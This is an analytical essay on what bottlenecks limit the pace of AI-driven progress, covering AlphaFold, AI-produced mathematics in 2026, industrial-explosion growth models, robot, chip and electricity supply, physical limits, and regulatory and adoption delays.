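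Control works if somebody can measure and correct a system faster than its errors grow. Suppose a pinball table has magnets that nudge the ball after every bounce. If a camera locates the ball to within a millimetre, the error grows to about five millimetres by the next bounce, and the magnets correct it again. They could keep the ball on course indefinitely, even though measurements that precise would allow a prediction of only two bounces. An insulin pump works on the same principle. It measures a patient's blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts the dose, so it doesn't need a forecast for next Tuesday.

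Nobody can push a hurricane off course this way, because it contains far too much energy, but people can avoid the damage by building on higher ground. Control is least useful when the unknown is a fact about the world. A doctor can adjust a dose as a patient's condition changes, but if a drug causes cancer after ten years, correcting the dose then is too late. Stockfish also has the advantage of complete information about the rules of chess and the position of every piece.

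### AlphaFold and the structures it learned from

The best-known case of AI replacing experiments is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments had measured them. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

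AlphaFold did this by inference from existing data. Physicists know the laws that govern folding, but simulating every atom takes enormous computing power. DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that researchers had measured and deposited in a public database since 1971. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so these paired mutations help predict the protein's shape. Repeating the measurements would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 per structure.

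AlphaFold has therefore produced more than a thousand predictions for every experimental structure it learned from, and it may not have needed all of those structures. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained an open version of the system on about 10,000 protein chains and lost surprisingly little accuracy. This supports Yudkowsky's view that better methods can learn more from less data, although DeepMind had already used the full set of structures to design the method.

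In 2021 DeepMind was confident in AlphaFold's predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches have no fixed shape. In 2023 Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with new measurements and advised researchers to treat even confident predictions as hypotheses. The predictions also don't show whether blocking a protein will cure a patient. There is no database of 170,000 well-measured answers to that question, and each new entry would require a clinical trial.

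### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians don't need patients or particle accelerators, so better reasoning should help them sooner than anyone else. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had corrected the set in the meantime and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but those changes can't explain such a large increase.

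AI also moved on to problems that no person had solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found answers in existing papers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

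OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 more. OpenAI supplied proofs for many of the others in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be right or fixable, with some errors, possibly serious, among the rest.

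The firmest result came from another company, Anthropic. On 20 November its researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean version of the proof is 17 million lines long. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* quotes the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

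Generations of capable mathematicians had failed to prove it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were already close to the limit in mathematics. Alpöge suggested the first approach but writes that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. The models also learned from centuries of human mathematics, much as AlphaFold learned from measured proteins. Credit is sometimes disputed. When OpenAI announced an earlier set of results, critics told Scientific American that the company had passed over crucial recent work by people.

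A Lean proof doesn't necessarily verify the written paper it accompanies. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, doesn't match the paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

A more basic complaint concerns OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists mathematically. OpenAI described this as part of another famous prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official statement specifically excludes such existence proofs unless they also establish further properties. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether it is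 the theorem they wanted.

Mathematicians also have to read proofs, and their attention has become a bottleneck now that proofs are suddenly plentiful. On 24 November OpenAI published a long paper on how fast computers can multiply grids of numbers. Two outside researchers noticed that one of its intermediate steps, if correct, answered a question open since the early 1970s. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not mentioned this, and that nobody has yet confirmed the step.

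### Quick tests and slow ones

Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a comment Yudkowsky made after the proof, predicting that the same methods would "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The need for a definite test largely explains the difference between mathematics and medicine. A computer can check even a 17-million-line proof in hours, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. If each attempt needs a trial in which patients take a drug for a year, an equally intelligent AI can make very few.

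The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that a shortage of reasoning had held mathematics back. They are much weaker evidence about biology, where nobody has yet separated the delays caused by poor ideas from those caused by slow tests. But biology may not have to stay slow. Before AlphaFold, each protein structure also took months to determine, but DeepMind could quickly test its predictions against stored measurements.

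A superintelligence could help other fields most by finding quick tests, such as a simulated liver that reliably shows which drugs are toxic. Researchers would still have to check the simulation against real livers, just as they would have to check any early measurement meant to shorten a drug trial.

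## Capital, machines and energy

A simulated liver needs computers, a robotic laboratory needs robots, and both need electricity. However good the ideas are, somebody has to build this equipment. The supply of equipment can multiply because factories make machines for more factories, whereas a clinical trial that follows patients for a year always takes a year.

### Machines that build machines

Suppose each machine makes enough goods in a year to build *a* new machines, the owners reinvest a fraction *f* of those goods, and a machine lasts T years on average. The stock of machines then grows at the rate

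g = fa − 1/T

and its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, is 0.69/g years.

Each machine here includes the floor space and power supply that go with it. If *a* is 0.8, machines last ten years and the owners of 1,000 machines reinvest half of the output, they add 400 machines in a year and lose 100. The stock then grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and doubles in 2.3 years. The doubling time would fall to about one year if the owners reinvested everything, or if engineers doubled the output of each machine. If the owners reinvested only an eighth, the new machines would just replace the old ones and the stock would not grow.

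Engineers can raise *a* by making machines that are cheaper to build or that run all night. Making them last longer helps less, since even machines that never wore out would take 1.7 years to double. Owners and governments, not engineers, decide what share is reinvested.

Construction also takes time. If new machines start work D years after the builders commit the materials, the growth rate g satisfies g = fa × e^(−gD) − 1/T. The table keeps the other numbers from the example and shows how long the stock takes to double.

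| Output per machine | No delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 times as much | 9 weeks | 7 months |
| 100 times as much | 6 days | 3 months |

Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold improvement makes growth about ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only a little more than twice as fast if there is a one-year delay. As in Amodei's forecast for biology, a much better designer is worth much more only if it can also shorten the delay.

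Some of the wait is physically unavoidable. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to raise the share of its chips that work. But he thinks robot crews working day and night could put up most industrial buildings in three to six months, instead of the usual one to two years.

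### The industrial explosion

Today's economy grows far more slowly than these examples. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) attributes this to the supply of workers. A firm has little reason to build more lathes than it can find machinists for. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make the workers, reinvestment would be much more profitable.

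Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described what might follow in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages.

| Stage | Pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Physical output rises tenfold within a few years | Expert guidance for everyone who does physical work |
| Robots replace the workers | Machines double about once a year, and later faster | How long present factories would need to make their own worth of equipment, and the fall in costs as production accumulates |
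| Tiny machines build things from molecules | Doubling in days or weeks | Cost trends extended a long way, and the speed at which living things reproduce |

The tenfold gain in the first stage looks too high. Binder reports that a manufacturing plant more productive than 90% of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as management, research and workers' education. Closing that part of the gap at every plant would raise output by something like 17%. A tenfold gain would require AI to invent better methods, and people would still have to build the equipment for them.

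For the third stage, biology shows that fast reproduction is physically possible. According to a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. But the flies eat fruit that took a tree months to grow. A machine that starts from rock and sunlight also has to turn those into usable materials and energy.

### What input-output tables imply

The second stage has the firmest support because Binder calculated it from government statistics. The US tables for 2017 record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other industry, and companion tables record the equipment each one holds. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he used them to calculate the fastest the whole system could grow if machines did all the work using today's methods and every industry ran around the clock. He then added the complications one by one.

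| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder and cleaner energy replaces fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Buildings take 6 months to come into use and equipment 1 month | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

The robots themselves barely slow this economy's growth. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour. A robot that works almost without a break pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double, because it also needs steelworks, power stations and machine tools.

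His method assumes that inputs are needed in fixed proportions (σ = 0), which makes bottlenecks as severe as possible. Output still grows quickly because the economy can make more of every input. A low σ therefore stops growth only if the economy cannot make more of an essential input, which today has mostly been people.

The existing economy isn't set up for this kind of growth, because it makes a lot of restaurant meals and few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also modelled the shift to one that is, keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so small, but electricity and other utilities are already a large industry and expensive to expand. If investors put half of output into growth and new plant takes half a year to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double and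 another 2.3 to double again.

Better use of known methods would speed up growth. A workplace without people needs no offices, canteens or payroll department. Equipment could be less durable, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of that time. Some old methods would also return. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but used less machinery per ton of steel, which is an advantage when labour is nearly free. Binder estimates a combined doubling time of four to eight months, though he is unsure of several of the components.

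Binder assumes machines that can do every necessary job about as well as people, and no new technology beyond that. If he is right, such machines are enough for yearly doublings, and superintelligence would only shorten the doubling time.

### Objections to yearly doubling

Other estimates that assume full automation are also about a year. Because they share that assumption, their agreement is little evidence of whether it will hold. Vasco Grilo, who republished *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, accepts that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but thinks it provides very little evidence of how likely one is.

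Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone who used to do the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Unlike Jones and Tonetti's formula, this estimate assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining task, but it is too high if that task requires training like an electrician's. It also assumes that the remaining task makes up no more than a twentieth of the work in the industries that matter for growth.

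China's history is a harder test. For about three decades after 1980, its economy grew by roughly 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. It had hundreds of millions of farm workers to move into factories, and later in that period it invested more than 40% of its output. Binder's economy would double in about 20 months if it reinvested half its output. The comparison doesn't refute him, because much of China's investment went into housing and roads, which don't make machines, and skilled engineers remained scarce. But it does suggest that real economies grow far more slowly than their equipment would allow, even when they have plenty of workers.

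Some readers of the series asked who would buy so much. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a rich American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. For demand beyond that, he and others point to rivalry between firms and between states. If two equal countries could both grow at Binder's maximum rate, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have twice the output of the second within two years. Such rivalry is an unpleasant reason to expect rapid growth, since much of the output might be weapons.

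### Robots

Factories currently make very few of the machines that matter most to this argument. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The mature robotic arm industry makes about 570,000 arms a year, and its output doubles only every eight years.

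Wartime production offers evidence of how much a sudden rise in demand can speed up manufacturing. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber went from almost nothing to an industry in four years. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. These cases show what determined governments can do with human workers, but those governments had car factories to convert, while robot makers would have to build much of their supply chain.

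The scarcest part of a humanoid robot is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of cameras, batteries and bearings would be enough for far more. Making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision of chipmaking, so Denain and Rivière expect new suppliers to expand output quickly.

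According to one set of estimates, if useful robots set off a rush of demand at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. On the same estimates, 5 to 10 million is plausible and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. New factories take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so little extra output would arrive in the first year. The estimates leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary people run the expansion.

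The world might have several million humanoids by 2031, compared with a human workforce of more than three billion. Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year. The two robot counts are not vastly different, because fully automating heavy industry takes far fewer robots than fully automating everything.

Today's robots may be of little use because of their hardware or their software. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards software as the explanation. The history of remote control supports her view. People have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots, so fairly simple hardware can do skilled work when a skilled person controls it. Capable AI should be able to control it too. A superintelligence might get good work out of cruder, cheaper robot hands,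 which would ease the shortage of reducers, but it would still have to wait for factories to make them.

### Chips and memory

Binder's treatment of chips may be the weakest part of his case. Robots and AI systems both run on chips, but his fastest-growing economy devotes only 0.5% of its output to data centres. He gets this figure from an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. In his table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, though he writes in his summary that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

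A commenter in the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a more basic doubt about whether money can expand an industry as complicated as chipmaking every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories at once. He also granted that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry, and they may well do so. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it delivered roughly fifty in 2025. Adding all industrial machinery together in one table amounts to assuming that a maker of printing presses could supply them.

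Chip factories are slow to build as well. TSMC, the leading manufacturer, started work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there late in 2024. Memory became scarce in the meantime. SK Hynix of South Korea said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. Its competitor Micron estimates that the memory AI chips use takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Each extra AI server therefore leaves much less memory for phones and laptops. New factories can relieve such a shortage, but only after two or three years.

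Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes between better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. Better software works immediately on chips that are already running. Better designs have to be manufactured first, usually in existing factories, and greater production needs new factories. Extra intelligence can therefore ease a chip shortage fastest through software, though researchers need computing power to find the improvements. If a superintelligence found a way to do the same work with a tenth of the computing, it would achieve in weeks what would otherwise take years of construction. Capable AI would also find some of these savings, but nobody knows how many it would miss.

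### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. It projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure but still only about 3% of the world's electricity. In Binder's model, all utilities double in a little over four years, so they would have to grow at close to the rate of data centres, even though the industry is more than 50 times as large.

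Adding power capacity takes years. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, found in 2025 that buyers of large transformers waited 128 weeks on average. Some buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of five years or more. Georgia's two newest nuclear reactors each took a little over ten years from the first concrete to commercial operation. Power plants also need a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed between 2018 and 2024 took more than four years from requesting a connection to starting operation, about twice as long as projects completed in the early 2000s.

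Binder leaves such backlogs out of his calculation because they are queues. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has orders for 250. A new customer waits two and a half years, even if each transformer takes only a few months to make. A second factory would cut the wait in half. His argument is sound for estimating how fast an economy could grow once it had enough factories. But the queue still delays anyone who wants to build a data centre before 2030, just as a physical limit would. Manufacturers are also slow to add factories because these could stand empty if the AI boom ended, a risk that even a brilliant engineer can't remove.

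Builders with enough money already find ways around a lack of grid power. The AI company xAI ran trailer-mounted gas turbines at its Memphis data centre before the grid could supply enough electricity. The world can also build generating capacity fast. China added more than 300 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, which at typical Chinese output would produce about 350 TWh a year, over 70% of what all the world's data centres used. The shortage is of power delivered at all hours to particular places, through lines that need approval before anyone can build them. Texas, a popular location for data centres, paused grid approvals for them, and such a pause delays a project however quickly its owners could build.

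Capable AI could do most of what would help. It could study connection requests faster, plan construction, and shift computing to hours when power is plentiful. Superintelligence would add more if it found substitutes for what is scarce, such as a transformer that needs no special steel, or a cheap battery that lets solar panels supply a data centre all night. Storage matters a good deal for growth. Binder finds that an economy running on solar power with four hours of batteries would double about every 18 months, compared with 11 months for one that burns fossil fuels freely, and he agrees with a critic that four hours is not enough.

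Energy also limits how fast the energy supply itself can grow. A solar panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as it took to make. If all of that energy went into making more panels, the stock would still take at least about eight months to double. This minimum depends heavily on the panel's design, unlike the time concrete takes to harden. If a panel took a tenth of the energy to make, the energy limit on doubling time would fall to under a month.

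### Physical limits

Shortages of transformers, memory and reducers hold back building this decade. Other limits come from physics or geology and matter only once industry has grown a great deal. The table shows how many doublings away each physical or geological limit is (or halvings, for the energy used per computation).

| Limit | Today | At the limit | Factors of two left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per computing operation | 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 17 |
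| Waste heat | 20 terawatts | About 1,200 terawatts | 6 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 20 terawatts | About 174,000 terawatts | 13 |
| Oil, with present methods | Today's economy | An economy four times as large | 2 |

The computing figure is based on a server described by Binder, which performs 30 million billion simple operations a second and draws 12 kilowatts. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erases about a thousand bits, which is a rough assumption, the server uses more than 100,000 times the minimum energy. Computers that never erased anything could in principle go below that minimum. Chips are therefore nowhere near the limit, and better designers could go on finding improvements for a long time.

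Waste heat is a much closer limit on growth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, but today's 20 terawatts is too little to warm the planet noticeably. At 60 times that level, the heat would come to about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, a little less than the warming effect of all human emissions so far. If energy use keeps growing tenfold per century, as Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* assumes, it would take almost 180 years to reach that level. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would get there in six. Solar panels on the ground add less heat than reactors, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, so using them instead could allow a few more doublings.

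Binder worries less about minerals than about oil. He estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, but this would hardly slow growth because mining is only about 1% of output. Building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, but substitutes exist, including fuel made from coal or gas.

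Critics worry more about how long it takes to open a mine than about the amount of ore. Building a mine takes about three years, and S&P Global found an average of about 16 years from discovery to production. Three years of construction need not prevent yearly doubling, since miners could open eight times as much capacity in each three-year round as in the last. They would have to start building all of it in advance, though, and know where to dig. AI of either level could save years of searching for ore in geological data. A superintelligence might find deposits that everyone else had missed, but it couldn't increase the amount of copper in the ground.

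The value of faster growth also depends on how close the heat limit is. If capable AI lets industry double every year and superintelligence lets it double every three months, industry reaches 60 times its present size in about six years with capable AI and in a year and a half with superintelligence. If heat then stops growth on Earth, superintelligence will have delivered the same capacity four and a half years sooner. It would be worth far more if it also let output grow beyond that point, by getting more use out of each joule or by moving heavy industry into space, where the heat would not warm the Earth.

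## Regulation and adoption by people and firms

Many limits on AI exist only because people chose them or have not changed their habits, unlike waste heat, which would limit industry whatever people wanted. For example, the law requires a doctor's signature, a bank's procedures assume that a clerk reads each form, and a patient wants to hear bad news from a person. People could change any of this without discovering or building anything, but many people usually have to agree first, which can take longer than building a power station.

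### Licences, liability and sign-off

Some rules keep machines out of a task, and others require a person to check the result. American healthcare has plenty of both. States license doctors, and three federal agencies regulate AI tools, according to *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024). In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang quote the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy". He exaggerates, but they also give some good examples of jobs that people still do for reasons other than a lack of better AI. The London Underground pays its drivers nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace them at least partly has existed for decades. In San Francisco, police officers still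 direct traffic at rush hour.

Compulsory human sign-off acts like the slow task in a weak-link model. Suppose a radiologist spends four minutes looking at each scan and six minutes writing the report. An AI that writes the report lets her handle two and a half times as many scans. A superintelligence that also reads the scan perfectly in a tenth of a second would not increase that number, because the law would still require her to spend four minutes on each scan. If the regulator required her to check only one scan in ten, she could handle 25 times as many as she could without AI.

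Better AI could help change the rule by making it easier to show that it's unnecessary. Say radiologists miss something important in 1% of scans, and the regulator wants to be 95% confident that the AI misses less. If the AI's true rate is 0.5%, a test needs about 2,600 scans to have a 90% chance of meeting that standard. If the AI misses almost nothing, about 300 scans are enough. Even the larger test is small for a big hospital, so most of the delay would probably come from hearings, lawsuits and the legislature's timetable.

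Measuring the risk of rare disasters takes far more evidence. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than American drivers. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need five and a half years, however good their software. Ten thousand cars would need less than seven months, but cities would first have to allow that many unproven cars onto their streets. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, uses self-driving in his World Bank slides as an example of the same circular problem. He thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows improvement.

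Liability can keep people in a task even if no rule requires them. If a patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed accepted practice has a defence in court, but one who left the decision to a program may not, even if the program makes fewer mistakes. Hospitals also have little reason to adopt a tool that nobody pays them to use. *Meeting the Moment*, from the US National Academy of Medicine, reports that an earlier generation of diagnostic programs fell out of use, partly because doctors had no incentive to adopt them.

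### Factory electrification

Firms can be slow to adopt a technology even when no law prevents it. The classic case is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920 and reached roughly 80% by the end of the 1920s.

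A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a shaft near the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and put the machines where the shafts could reach. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some coal but gained little else.

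The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David found that the spread of these motors could account statistically for about half the difference.

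The delay was partly due to architects and engineers having to work out how to design the new factories, which a clever adviser could have sped up. But electricity also had to become cheap, and the old factories were still making money. An owner keeps an old factory as long as its running costs are lower than the full cost of a new one. Suppose an old mill spends $1.00 on wages and fuel for each yard of cloth, and a new building would add 30 cents a yard. If electric machines cut wages and fuel to 80 cents, cloth from the new mill costs $1.10 a yard, and the owner waits until the old mill wears out. If the machines cut them to 50 cents, the cloth costs 80 cents and she rebuilds at once.

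A big enough improvement can therefore shorten the wait for adoption from decades to a year or two, even if no one becomes more open to change. This is a reason to expect superintelligence to spread faster than capable AI, at least where the person who loses out from delay also makes the decision.

How quickly a technology is adopted depends a great deal on who decides. *Diffusion of clean technologies*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, measures how long energy technologies took to get from a prototype to 1% of their market. Nuclear power took less than 20 years in France, where the state owned the electricity company and had decided to adopt the technology. Solar panels took more than 50 years, and direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took 60.

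### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan build a general theory on cases like electrification. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products that apply them, and the spread of those products through society each have their own speed limit. The table illustrates these stages with a legal example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. The last two rows extend the example.

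| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | Research |
| Innovation | A legal research tool that uses the model | Product design and testing |
| Adoption | Lawyers start to use the tool | Learning and trust |
| Diffusion | Law firms change their staffing and fees, and courts change their rules | Agreement among many people |

A more capable model speeds up the first stage and perhaps the second, but Kapoor and Narayanan deny that it can overcome the barriers to diffusion. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the downsides of keeping it have become obvious. They add that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation keeps the real bottlenecks in place.

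Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for slow diffusion comes partly from decisions with serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and Kapoor and Narayanan think safety is a major reason. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

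The story gives good reason for caution with new tools. It is weaker evidence that capability can't help, because a capable AI that audited Epic's data might well have spotted the problem with the antibiotics.

In another of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI added them. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so better product design removed that barrier in a day. Removing other barriers might mean writing a training manual, connecting a new tool to a firm's old database, or adapting to the way each employee already works, and capable AI could do most of this. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger when many people have to agree, as with air traffic control, because a lack of knowledge isn't what delays adoption there.

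Ramani and Wang reached similar conclusions two years earlier in The Gradient. They argue that people already know how to overcome many constraints on growth, but social and political barriers stop them. They also expect AI to make some of these barriers worse. Anyone who opposes a building project can use AI to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which somebody then has to answer. Lawyers once settled multimillion-dollar deals in 15 pages because retyping was tedious, but with AI they can draft terms for a thousand unlikely events and argue about them for weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar arms race in law and scientific research. Opponents with equally good AI can cancel each other's gains, and better AI for both sides may only make the documents longer.

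On Kapoor and Narayanan's view, slow adoption would delay superintelligence as well as its benefits, because researchers need feedback from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in a relatively isolated laboratory. Mathematics is a counterexample to their view, because AI's rapid progress on the FrontierMath problems did not require mathematicians to reorganise their profession first. The argument is stronger for skills such as running a hospital ward, which a computer can't test by itself.

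### What programmers and firms have done so far

Kapoor and Narayanan's claim concerns the use of AI, so they do not count an impressive or disappointing new model as evidence either way. Their original essay cites an August 2024 survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

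These estimates imply that people were 25% more productive in each hour they used AI. If better AI doubled that to 50% and people used it for the same number of hours, productivity would rise by at most 1.75%. Tripling the hours without improving the AI would raise productivity by up to 2.6%.

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that it raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A study by He and colleagues (2026) found that 802 developers produced pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they join the main program, so it falls between writing code and releasing software. Output seems to have grown less at stages closer to the user, but the two studies used different measures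 and different developers, so they don't prove this.

The results of Demirer and colleagues fit a simple bottleneck model in which the time needed for a release is the sum of the times its steps take. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and releases become 1.3 times as frequent, coding must originally have taken about 36% of the time. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise the number of releases by only 56%. An AI that made coding a hundred times as fast as it was without AI would deliver about 19% more releases than present AI does. The calculation is rough because the 180% increase in coding is the largest effect they found and may not apply to the same projects as the 30% increase in releases. It also assumes that AI never speeds up planning, testing or review. If superintelligence did those steps too, releases could rise much further, but users would still have limited time to try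 new software.

The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Both numbers come from the same US Census Bureau question. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in a little under five years; if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will take under three. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. This comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it should, however, because a firm can answer yes to the Census question after changing very little, whereas the motor figures measure the share of power that motors supplied.

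Larger companies are further ahead in adopting AI. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their earnings, the same share as the year before.

This is evidence against fast results, but it doesn't rule out growing benefits. If a firm's gain rose from 1% of earnings to 10%, the 37% figure would not change, because the firm was already reporting an effect. Competition can also force firms to pass their savings on to customers, who benefit while the firms' earnings stay the same.

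In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who found average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Thompson agreed with them that AI so far looks like a normal technology in the economic data. The critic oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to follow the pattern of past technologies. That is right, and the figures above mostly describe systems well short of superintelligence. They show that a lot of capability can go unused for years, but they do not show how firms would respond to much more capable systems.

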